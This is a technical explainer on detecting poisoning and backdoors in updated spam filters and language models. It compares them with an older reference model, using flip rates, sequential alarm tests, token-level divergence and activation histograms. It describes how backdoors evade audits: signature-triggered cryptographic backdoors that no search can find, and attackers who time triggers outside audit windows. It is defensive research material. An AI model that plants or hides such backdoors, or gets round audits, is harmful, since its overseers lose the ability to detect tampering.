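The audit team also needs to control the logs and keep them in storage that the training team cannot alter. The training software should never read the logs, because if the next version of the filter learned from the March filter's labels, the two would agree more often and the comparison would be less useful. The March filter's labels should also stay secret, because an attacker who could see them could search for adverts that both filters accept.

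Even then, the auditor depends on the provider to copy every message. The auditor can test this by sending a few harmless messages from ordinary accounts, without warning the operators, and checking that they all appear in the log. The log contains private mail, so the team should limit who can read it and how long it keeps the full text.

### When to sample the traffic

If the reference model is cheap to run, the provider should run it on every message. A large language model may cost too much for that, so the provider can run it on only a share of them. AWS lets operators choose what percentage of requests to copy and change that percentage during a test.

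A random sample gives a good estimate of the overall flip rate but can easily miss rare cases. Suppose a backdoor's trigger appears in five messages a day. With a 10% sample, the chance of missing all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. Over a week, the chance of missing all 35 falls to 2.5%, but a single sampled message may go unnoticed among thousands of flips unrelated to the backdoor.

The provider can do better by sampling more heavily where it expects poison. It might run the March filter on all 10,000 daily messages from senders who first appeared after March, and on 10% of the other 90,000. This takes 19,000 runs instead of 100,000. To estimate the total number of flips, the auditor gives each message a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, as Google recommends for sampled data. If the new senders' mail produces 500 flips and the 10% sample produces 650, the estimate is

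500 + 10 × 650 = 7,000.

One version of Visa's design saves computation by running the old models only if retraining on a batch has changed the current model by an unusually large amount. This could miss targeted poisoning, which may change the model very little overall.

The auditor can reduce computation more safely by logging every input but running the reference model on only a sample at first. If any results in the sample look suspicious, the auditor can run the reference model on the rest. The provider can do these runs at night, when its machines are less busy, as long as it saved the features and table values when each message arrived.

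## Measuring divergence and setting an alarm level

A paired run gives the auditor two labels and two scores for every message. To use them, the auditor needs a measure of divergence and an alarm level, the divergence above which someone investigates.

### Four ways to measure divergence

The flip rate for n messages is

flip rate = (1/n) × Σ [current label ≠ reference label],

where the bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. This measure ignores the direction of a flip, which matters because a spammer wants messages to move from spam to legitimate. If the 5,000 daily flips to legitimate in the earlier example rose to 5,500 and the 2,000 flips to spam fell to 1,500, the flip rate would still be 7%, so the auditor should count each direction separately.

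Most filters first compute a score, such as the probability that a message is spam, and then compare it with a cut-off to get the label. The mean score difference is

(1/n) × Σ (current score − reference score).

A negative value means the current filter is more lenient on average, but the mean can hide a large change in a few messages. If the scores of 500 messages out of 100,000 fall from 0.95 to 0.05, the mean falls by 0.0045, as it would if every score fell by 0.0045. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) squares each difference before averaging, which gives large changes more weight. The result is 0.00405 in the first case and 0.00002 in the second.

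Other measures compare whole probability distributions, which helps when a model chooses among many labels or words. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i)),

where the sum covers every possible output i. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping P and Q changes the answer, so researchers often average the two directions. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

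JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

It always lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and a message's spam probability falls from 0.52 to 0.48. The label flips, but the JS divergence is only 0.0008. Another message's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, so its label stays the same, but the JS divergence is 0.14. The second message may deserve more attention, because a patient attacker has to move scores towards the cut-off before any labels flip.

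### How error rates limit the flip rate

Two models' error rates put only loose limits on how often the models disagree. Let a be the share of messages that only the current filter gets wrong, b the share that only the reference gets wrong, and c the share that both get wrong. The error rates are then

e(current) = a + c and e(reference) = b + c.

With two possible labels, the filters disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so the flip rate is a + b. It follows that

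|e(current) − e(reference)| = |a − b| ≤ a + b,

and

a + b = e(current) + e(reference) − 2c ≤ e(current) + e(reference).

The flip rate lies between the difference and the sum of the two error rates. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They could disagree on as little as 1% of cases, if the better one makes no new errors, or on as much as 19%, if they never get the same case wrong.

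The upper limit is a useful check on test results. A flip rate of 7% means the two filters' error rates on that day's mail add up to at least 7%. If the provider's tests show an error rate of 2% for each, the test messages must be easier than the live mail, or something is wrong with the comparison.

A similar relation holds for scores. Eaton and colleagues use the identity

D = 2 × (MSE₁ + MSE₂ − 2 × MSE of the averaged scores),

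where D is the mean squared difference between the models' scores and MSE is a model's mean squared error. Two inaccurate models can therefore agree closely if averaging their scores would barely reduce the error. This happens when they make the same mistakes, which could include mistakes caused by the same poison.

### How much clean models disagree

An alarm level of zero would trigger an alarm after every update, because clean models also disagree with each other. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained the same image classifier ten times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy was about 76% each time, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but pairs of runs disagreed on 15.2% of images on average.

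They then removed sources of randomness from the training of a smaller classifier. When they fixed the starting numbers and the order of the examples, models trained on ordinary processors were identical. Models trained on GPUs still classified 3.7% of images differently because of small variations in the hardware's calculations.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, varied the training data as well. For each of nine chemistry benchmarks, they trained small neural networks on ten random training sets from the same pool and compared all 45 pairs of networks. On average, paired networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the benchmark, but disagreed on the labels of 8.0% to 21.8% of test molecules. In one benchmark, the accuracy gap was 1.8 points and the networks disagreed on 16.1% of the molecules.

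These datasets were small, with between 304 and 4,658 training molecules, and any two training sets had only about 40% of the pool in common. A spam filter's monthly update may keep most of the earlier data, so its predictions should flip less between versions. The study is good evidence that two models with similar accuracy can differ on many predictions, but its flip rates are not a guide to what a spam provider should expect.

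Clean updates can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 on five sets of tasks and measured how toxic its outputs became. At strict settings, their test flagged all five versions every time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe an inexpensive test that can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Auditors can therefore detect a change fairly easily, but it is harder to decide whether the change is larger than a clean update would cause.

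### Setting the alarm from clean updates

The provider can measure benign change by practising updates on data it trusts:

1. Collect reports from vetted accounts for several past months.
2. For each month, retrain the filter several times with different random choices and different samples of the data.
3. Run each new filter and its reference on the same mail, and record the flip rate in each direction, overall and for each group of messages.
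4. Set the alarm level from the spread of the results.

For setting an alarm level, the spread of the flip rate matters more than its average. In the ImageNet experiment, the flip rate had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points, so 16% would have been surprising even though 15.2% was normal. That spread includes only the randomness of training, and learning from new, unpoisoned data would widen it.

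The provider can set the alarm a fixed number of standard deviations above the average flip rate of clean updates, or at the highest flip rate among n clean updates. Under the second rule, if the next update is also clean and comes from the same process, its flip rate is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/(n + 1). The provider needs 19 clean updates to limit that chance to 5%, and 99 to limit it to 1%.

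*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), a study of text classifiers, uses scores on clean examples to set a separate threshold for each predicted label, then measures the false-alarm rate on other clean examples. The mail provider should do both, because messages that the current filter labels legitimate may have a different benign flip rate from those it labels spam, and an alarm level that fits the practice updates may not fit new ones. The provider can set thresholds on the models' internal activity in the same way.

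If 1,000 honest sources sent data each day, the 95th-percentile threshold that Visa's patent application suggests would flag about 50 of them.

Several mistakes can put the alarm in the wrong place:

- If all the practice updates use one month's data, they all learn about the same new spam, so their spread understates honest learning.
- Ten models give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because one odd model affects nine of them.
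- If the trusted data contains poison, the alarm level will be too high.
- Benign change grows as the reference ages, so the practice updates should span the same length of time as the real comparison.

The operator can also reduce the noise. Prastalo and Jablonka found that averaging the outputs of several models, each trained on its own random sample, cut the flip rate by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. This requires several times as much training. They also showed that one extra retraining can identify unstable cases. When they ranked the molecules by instability, the top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the flips. In a poisoning audit, a flip on a message that clean retrainings usually label the same way deserves more attention than a flip on a borderline message.

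### An attack that the overall rate hides

A second hypothetical provider also handles 100,000 messages a day. Clean updates change the model's prediction for 2% of messages on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between updates. The provider sets its alarm three standard deviations above the average, at 3.5%.

An attack then flips 500 messages a day, all from one group of 1,000, such as adverts for watches. Benign change would have flipped 10 of the 500 anyway, so the attack adds 490 flips:

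overall rate = (2,000 + 490) / 100,000 = 2.49%

group rate = (20 + 490) / 1,000 = 51%.

The overall rate has risen by 0.49 points, which is less than one standard deviation. If flip rates follow a normal distribution, about one clean update in six would produce a rise that large. But the group's rate has risen from 2% to 51%.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same effect in experiments on monitoring AI output quality. When quality fell in only one topic, a single test across all topics never detected the fall, even when it checked 30% of the outputs with a more expensive model. Separate tests for each topic did detect it.

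Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the provider tests 100 groups at a 5% level and the tests are independent, a clean update has a 99.4% chance of setting off at least one alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at or below 1%, the provider tests each of the 100 groups at 0.01%. This limit holds even if the groups overlap.

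It costs little in this example. The flip rate in a group of 1,000 varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 points. Adding the variation of 0.5 points between updates gives

√(0.44² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.67 points.

With a normal approximation, the alarm level for each group is about 4.5%. It would rise only to 5.2% if the provider tested 10,000 groups. About 25 extra flips in one group would set off the 4.5% alarm, while setting off the overall alarm would take about 1,500. In practice, some groups vary more than others, so the provider should set each group's alarm level using the spread it measured for that group.

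The provider should list the groups before it looks at the results. It could group messages by the sender's domain, the age of the sender's account, language or topic. If the auditor finds a suspicious group by searching today's flips, the correction for multiple tests doesn't account for all the groups the search could have found. Testing the same group on tomorrow's mail avoids this problem.

An attack can still escape detection if it does not match any of the groups. If the 500 messages were spread evenly over 50 groups of 1,000, each group's rate would rise only from 2% to about 3%.

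### Testing continuously

A provider that monitors its filter will test it many times, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that an ordinary test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise an alarm about a stable model. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) reports that checking ten times at the 5% level raised the false-alarm rate to 21%. Using 0.5% for each check lowered the rate to 3%.

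Constant checking is worse because it can raise many false alarms. Li studied AI models that grade the outputs of other AI products. He tested a method he describes as standard in the industry, which repeats a statistical test on recent results after every new observation. It raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

To judge whether an update was unusual, the auditor should treat the whole month as one observation, because more days of mail do not always add evidence about the update. Both filters stay the same between updates, so if chance makes April's filter unusually different from the reference, the flip rate may be high all month. Daily figures are better for spotting changes in the mail, such as a campaign that starts to use a backdoor trigger on the 15th.

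A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would not set off an alarm individually. If x(t) is the flip rate after update t, and μ is the benign average, the sum is

C(t) = max(0, C(t − 1) + x(t) − μ − k), starting from C(0) = 0.

The auditor subtracts a small allowance, k, so that ordinary variation does not build up, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a level h. At the second provider, μ is 2%. Suppose k is 0.25 points and h is 2 points. An attack that keeps adding 0.49 points makes the sum grow by about 0.24 points per update, so the alarm comes after eight or nine updates. The simple alarm at 3.5% would take about 46 updates on average, because each update would have a 2% chance of exceeding it.

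If flip rates on clean updates are normally distributed, this CUSUM would give a false alarm about once in 340 updates, or once in 28 years. The calculation assumes that the benign average stays at 2% and that each update varies independently, which may not hold for long with a fixed reference. But the CUSUM's eight-month delay is long, given that the group test would catch the same attack after the first update.

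Li tested a relative of CUSUM called the Page–Hinkley test, with an alarm level set from clean data. It gave false alarms on 8% of unchanged streams and detected only 8% of cases in which a real software update had made the AI grader slightly more lenient. A different kind of test gave false alarms on 3% of unchanged streams and detected 97% of the cases. On a second dataset, the Page–Hinkley test detected 40% and the other test detected 83%.

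The more successful test works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the flip rate is too high. After each observation, the auditor multiplies the stake by a factor whose average is at most 1 if the flip rate is acceptable. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. If the auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however often the auditor checks. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

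Suppose the second provider accepts a flip rate of up to 5% in the watch group. The auditor could multiply the stake by 4 for each flip and by 0.842 for each message that does not flip. At a flip rate of exactly 5%, the average factor is

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 ≈ 1.

At the attack's rate of 51%, the stake would typically reach the alarm level of 20 after about five messages. With 100 groups, the Bonferroni correction raises that level to 2,000, which would take about twelve messages to reach.

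This calculation treats each message as a separate piece of evidence, but spam often arrives as many copies of the same text. If one copy flips, the others probably will too, even if the change is benign. The auditor should count near-identical messages once, or bet on the group's results for a whole update.

The stake also shrinks during quiet periods, by about 13% per message at the benign rate of 2%, so almost nothing is left after a day of 1,000 messages. The attack would then have to run for more than 200 messages before the stake returned to its original size. CUSUM avoids this problem because it never falls below zero. An auditor who prefers betting can restart the stake regularly, but each restart needs its own share of the false-alarm allowance. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which applies anytime-valid tests to models of loan risk, also uses restarts.

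Richter and colleagues' test is the closest of these to a paired run. It sends the same prompts to a baseline language model and the current one, scores both responses for a behaviour such as toxicity, and bets that the scores differ. The auditor can set a tolerance for benign change. In one experiment, the researchers set it to the difference between the original model and the same model with different settings for choosing words.

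They also removed the safety training from Llama 3 and compared the altered versions with the original. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, with false alarms below 5%. But the auditor has to choose which behaviour to score, and the researchers say the test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

### Comparing language models token by token

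Counting flips works poorly for long texts because a harmless change in one token can alter everything after it. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the number of requests a computer processed at once altered 0.32% to 0.59% of the tokens that two Llama models produced.

The auditor can avoid this by using the reference model to compute the probability of each token in the current model's response. *DiFR* notes that a model can process a finished text in one pass, often three to five times as fast as generating it.

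Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, used such a comparison to block backdoors in language models. For each token x(t), CleanGen calculates the ratio

s(t) = P(x(t) | earlier tokens, current model) / P(x(t) | earlier tokens, reference model).

If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and uses the reference model's choice instead. Five backdoor attacks succeeded on 20% to 77% of test queries without CleanGen and on 0% to 3% with it. On ordinary queries, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens.

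An auditor could record the ratios without replacing anything. But 5% of a 200-token response is ten tokens, so a few high ratios would not justify an alarm. One of the attacks added a short line to code, and CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens when the trigger was present than when it was absent. The auditor should therefore count the high ratios in each response and also look for words that get high ratios in many responses.

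Later tests of CleanGen gave mixed results. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) found that it worked with a trusted reference suited to the task, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found it stronger than another defence. *ConfGuard* (2025) objects that operators may struggle to find a clean model with the same tokenizer. An earlier version of the same model will often have the same tokenizer.

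In *Merge Hijacking* (2025), CleanGen did worse when the attacker wanted a wrong label instead of a fixed piece of text, and about 70% of those attacks still succeeded. The threshold of 20 may be part of the reason. A ratio can reach 20 only if the reference gives the token a probability of 5% or less, and when there are only a few labels to choose from, the reference may give the wrong one more than that. In tests on agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found only small and inconsistent differences in probability.

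Newer methods combine evidence from many texts. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on ordinary web text. The method finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, then counts which of these tokens recur most often. Fine-tuning a model on false facts about baking raised the scores of words such as "cake". In models with planted biases, the method found words related to more than a third of the biases without searching for any particular one.

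Large differences can also be trivial. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) looked for the positions where the KL divergence between two models was highest relative to their uncertainty. Its examples include one model using headings where the other used bold text.

In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) add a second stage to deal with benign differences. They study poisoning that makes a fine-tuned model insert chosen content whenever it performs a particular task, such as writing poetry. The base model first writes short responses to prompts from 141 tasks. Both models then compute next-token probabilities throughout these responses, and the method ranks the tasks by the average JS divergence between the two models' predictions.

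Fine-tuning on unpoisoned data also raises this divergence, so a high rank does not prove poisoning. The method therefore samples new responses from both models on the three highest-ranked tasks. It raises an alarm if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses to one of these tasks and in none of the base model's responses to that task.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models and report that it found the poisoned task and the inserted content across a range of settings, with few false alarms on clean models. It can miss attacks that affect fewer than 60% of responses or that target a task outside the list. In a paired run, the auditor could replace the task list with groups of live requests and search for repeated phrases in the groups where the two versions diverge most.

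## What agreement on live inputs cannot rule out

A paired run tests the two models only on the inputs that arrive while it is running. If the April filter has a backdoor, the log won't show it until a message with the trigger arrives.

### How long a rare trigger stays out of sight

Let q be the share of messages that contain the trigger. If every message has the same independent chance of containing it, the chance that n messages include none is (1 − q)^n. The chance of meeting at least one is therefore

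1 − (1 − q)^n.

If one message per million contains the trigger and the model receives 100,000 messages a day, the chance that it has received at least one message with the trigger is 9.5% after one day, 50% after a week and 95% after 30 days.

The formula also works in reverse. If n messages have arrived and none contained a trigger, the auditor can ask how common triggers might still be. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, a guide to small medical trials, answers the same question about side effects by solving

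(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs this long would contain no trigger, so statisticians call 3/n an upper limit with 95% confidence. For the mail provider, 30 days without a trigger give a limit of 3 in 3,000,000, or one per million.

| Trigger appears in one message per | Time needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
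|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 3 days |
| 1 million | 30 days |
| 10 million | 300 days |
| 100 million | 8 years |

These times apply if the provider runs the March filter on every message. On a 10% sample, each would be ten times as long.

An empty record is easy to misread. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on AI models whose tools failed at random, with only 50 trials in each set at the lower failure rates. At the three lowest rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, all 90 sets contained no failures. About 88 empty sets would be expected by chance, so the result reflected the number of trials and was not evidence about the models. On a graph, the effect under study would have seemed to disappear.

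A clean record is some evidence against a backdoor, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the April filter has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one message per million. One day without a trigger lowers that chance to 9.1%, and 30 days lower it to 0.6%. If the trigger appears in one message per 100 million, 30 days lower it only to 9.7%.

A confirmed finding is much stronger evidence. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a reproduced failure multiplies the odds by 1/ε, where ε is the test procedure's false-positive rate. With ε at 1%, a single finding would raise the auditor's estimate from 10% to 92%.

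AI developers have the same difficulty before launch. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model can behave safely in a small trial but give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They estimate the probability that each test query produces a given behaviour, and find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, which let them forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times the number they had tested. The method probably wouldn't help much with a backdoor that has a sharp trigger, because ordinary queries might show no trend to extrapolate.

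### When the attacker chooses the moment

The 3/n limit assumes that triggers arrive at a steady rate. That assumption is often reasonable for side effects in a clinical trial, which do not depend on when the trial ends, but an attacker can wait until an audit is over before sending a trigger.

At 100,000 messages a day, one trigger per million messages comes to about 36 a year. If they arrive evenly, a 30-day run has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the attacker sends all 36 on one day and the provider picks its 30 days at random, the chance is 30/365, or 8%. If the attacker knows the audit dates and avoids them, the chance is zero. A clean run in November therefore limits how common triggers were in only that month's mail.

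The provider can avoid this problem by running the comparison permanently, or by logging every input and running both models on the log later. Either way, the data will include inputs from the day of the attack.

The evidence may still come too late. A fraudulent invoice with the trigger may reach a company's accounts department before anyone looks at the log, and one such message may be all the attacker needs. The provider could hold every message that the March filter would block and the April filter would deliver, but in the earlier example that would delay 5,000 messages a day, most of them legitimate.

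### Seeing a trigger without noticing it

When a medical study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The 3/n limit accounts only for the number of cases. It assumes that the auditor would recognise any triggered message they saw, but a paired run shows only that the two models' labels differ.

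Consider the second provider, whose clean updates flip 2% of labels on average. In ten days it handles a million messages, and about 20,000 of them flip for ordinary reasons. Suppose ten more flip because they contain a trigger. Chance alone changes the number of ordinary flips by about

√(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 140,

and the variation of 0.5 percentage points between clean updates amounts to another 5,000. Nobody could detect ten extra flips from the total.

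The paired run has recorded all ten malicious flips, but only about one flip in 2,000 is malicious. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, described the same problem in systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. Because break-ins are rare, such a system's false-alarm rate limits its usefulness more than its detection rate does. For half of the second provider's flips to be malicious, the benign flip rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.001%.

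Checking only some of the flips weakens the 3/n limit. Let r be the chance that someone examines a triggered flip and recognises it. The auditor then finds triggers at a rate of q × r per message, and the upper limit on q becomes

3 / (n × r).

Suppose the second provider's staff examine a random 1% of flips for 30 days, about 600 messages, and find nothing suspicious. Even if they would have recognised every trigger they saw, the upper limit on the rate of triggered messages is 3/(3,000,000 × 0.01), or one message in 10,000, so the attacker could still be sending ten a day.

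The ten flips are easier to notice if the messages have something in common. If a phrase appears in ten messages and all ten flip, ordinary change is a very unlikely explanation, since 0.02^10 is about 10^(−17). Coincidences are more likely when a phrase appears in fewer messages. If a million different phrases each appeared in exactly two messages, both messages would flip by chance for about 400 of the phrases. If each phrase appeared in five messages, the expected number with five flips would be 0.003. Near-identical copies again count as one message.

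### A difference that no search can find

Instead of waiting for a trigger to appear, an auditor can search for one by sending invented messages to both filters and looking for a difference. Developers already use automated searches to find inputs that make a model misbehave. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some backdoors, no practical search of this kind can succeed.

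"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest contractor to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but this check misses rare inputs. The contractor could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that guarantees approval by making tiny changes to an application, such as in the last digits of the loan amount.

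The construction uses digital signatures. The backdoored model treats every input as three parts: the content w, a single bit y that stands for a label, and a string σ that might be a signature. If h is the original model, the backdoored model gives the output

- (−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y;
- h(w, y, σ), otherwise.

The attacker chooses the label, signs the content with a private key, and puts the signature in the third part of the input. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input. Someone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ.

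The formal theorem is that if strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist, then every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. "Black-box undetectable" means that an efficient program that can only query the model has at most a negligible advantage over guessing when it tries to tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Non-replicable" means that seeing triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones.

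For the signature construction, the proof also covers an auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored model. Finding even one input on which the two models differ is computationally infeasible, including for an auditor who can also read the backdoored model's parameters.

A simpler version of the construction uses a fixed checksum in place of the signature. If the checksum has n bits, chosen at random, any given input has a 2^(−n) chance of passing it by accident. With 100 bits, an auditor who tested 100,000 messages a day would wait more than 10^22 years on average for one to pass.

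### Why a paired run can still record the attack

The attacker has to send a signed message to benefit from the backdoor, and the paired run passes that message to both filters. The April filter returns the label the attacker chose. The March filter has no signature check, so it classifies the message like any other. If it labels the message spam, the log records a flip. The auditor doesn't need to find or forge a signature, because the attacker has supplied a valid one.

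*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task of judging an input that has already arrived. In its game, an attacker changes a function's answer on a randomly chosen trigger while leaving nearly all its other answers the same. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it received.

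One of the defender's strategies in the game is to predict what the original function would have output and compare that with the actual output. With unlimited computing power, this works if the altered function differs from the original on few enough inputs. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient strategy works for every function that a program of reasonable size can compute. The defender has to predict the original function's output because it does not have that function, whereas an auditor with an earlier version of the model can run it.

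The game also shows why the date of the reference matters. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could not tell which of two functions was the original, because each differs from the other on the same inputs. In a paired run, the attacker does choose the trigger, but the auditor has separate evidence of which model came first and whether it is clean.

If both filters descend from a model with a signature backdoor, the backdoor would cause no flip, and further training might not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of the backdoor survive further training because ordinary training examples never contain a valid signature, so training does not adjust the part of the model that checks for one.

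### What the theorem assumes

The theorem relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. The input must also be long enough to hold a signature, and the searcher must have limited computing power and no access to the private key.

The attacker must also control the training or be able to edit the finished model. A dishonest contractor or employee might be able to do this, but a spammer who can only send false reports cannot. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have this kind of protection. If training on those examples teaches a model which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. Poisoned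 labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easier of two rules, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and a defender with the same number of examples reached 85% to 93%. The harder rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both the attacker's models and the defender did about as well as guessing. For three poisoning attacks from earlier research, the defender's average accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

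The proof does not help the defender find the first trigger, because it assumes that the defender already has representative examples, full access to the model and enough computing power to repeat the training. It also excludes attackers who tailor the training inputs themselves to a secret key. A paired run could supply the examples, since each triggered flip that someone recognises is one, but ten might be too few. In Kaneko's experiment, both sides still performed at about chance after ten triggers, even with the easier rule.

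An auditor may find the signature check by reading the model's weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it. But in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, for a restricted class of deep networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that even someone with full access to the weights cannot detect.

### How retraining weakens the advantage

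In the theorem, the backdoored model is identical to the original apart from the backdoor, so a single difference would prove that something had changed. But two versions of a filter a month apart disagree on many messages for ordinary reasons. An auditor who tests them on invented messages will soon find differences, almost all of them harmless, and a signed message that triggers the backdoor in live mail is only one of thousands of disagreements.

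Counting phrases might not help either. Each signature depends on the content of its message, so ten signed messages with different content would carry ten different signatures and might have no phrase in common. The auditor could change one word of a flipped message and run it again. If the message was signed, the edit would invalidate the signature and the flip would probably disappear. But the edit can also remove a harmless flip if the message was close to the cut-off between spam and legitimate mail.

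The advantage returns when the two versions should behave almost identically, such as when engineers have only converted the filter to run on new hardware. In the earlier example, numerical noise changed 0.06% of labels, or 600 per million messages, which is far fewer to check than 20,000. On a fixed set-up that gives identical outputs every time, a single unexplained label change would justify an investigation.

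An attacker may also try to defeat the comparison itself. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports experiments on simulated control tasks in which poisoned data designed to stay close to a clean reference weakened detectors that screen training data against such a reference.

### What agreement supports for each kind of poisoning

How much agreement can rule out depends on what the attacker wanted. In the table below, agreement means that the flip rate stays within its benign range overall and in every group the auditor listed in advance. The table assumes a clean reference and no poisoned ancestor. The middle row matters most for an operator with few other defences, because NIST describes targeted poisoning as notoriously hard to defend against.

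| Attacker's aim | What agreement supports | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate poisoning: errors on all kinds of input | Strong evidence against serious damage, because the current model's error rate can exceed the reference's by no more than the flip rate | A loss of accuracy smaller than the flip rate |
| Targeted poisoning: wrong answers on chosen cases | Good evidence for groups with plenty of live messages; for example, no flips in 300 messages limits the group's flip rate to about 1% | Poisoning of cases that did not arrive, or that are spread thinly across the listed groups |
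| Backdoor: wrong answers only when a trigger is present | Evidence only that triggered messages were absent, or too few to stand out, during the run | A backdoor that the attacker has not used yet, or has used only a few times |

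## Comparing weights and internal activity

A paired run can reveal a backdoor only if someone sends the trigger. An auditor who has both model files can also compare the models' weights and activations, where a backdoor may leave traces even if the two versions agree on every ordinary message. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed until the next update. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it turns a particular input into an output.

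The simplest spam filters give each word a weight and add up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose an attacker has trained such a filter to treat the word "quillwort" in a footer as a sign of legitimate mail. No ordinary message contains the word, so comparing the two versions' outputs on ordinary mail doesn't reveal the change. But the word's weight is 0 in the earlier March version and −6 in the deployed April version, so an auditor who sorts the words by how much their weights changed will find it near the top.

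A neural network spreads what it has learned over millions or billions of weights, so an auditor can't look up a word. Training on clean data also changes many of these weights. Most methods therefore compare the suspicious update with clean updates, as the provider did when it set an alarm level for flips.

### Histograms of activations

Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, describe a method called MIST for image classifiers that operators update by fine-tuning. The defender needs a clean earlier model, its clean training set and some clean test images. MIST works as follows:

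1. Split the clean training set at random into two halves. Train a model from scratch on one half and fine-tune it on the other, to imitate a clean update. Pasini and colleagues did this 15 times.
2. Run the model from before the practice update and the model from after it on the same test images. For each class, take the images that the model assigns to that class and record the activations in one late layer.
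3. Scale these activations to lie between −1 and 1, and make a histogram of the share that falls into each interval.
4. For each class, measure the distance between the two histograms.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the real update, and check whether its distances fit the pattern of the practice updates.

The histograms are useful because the activations of individual units can differ greatly between two trainings of the same network, while their overall distribution is steadier. If p(b) is the share of activations in interval b, the distance for one class is

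d = √( Σ (p_after(b) − p_before(b))² ).

Let x be the list of distances for the real update, with one entry per class. Let μ be the average list for the practice updates, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each class's distance varies and which ones vary together. MIST combines everything into a single number, the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

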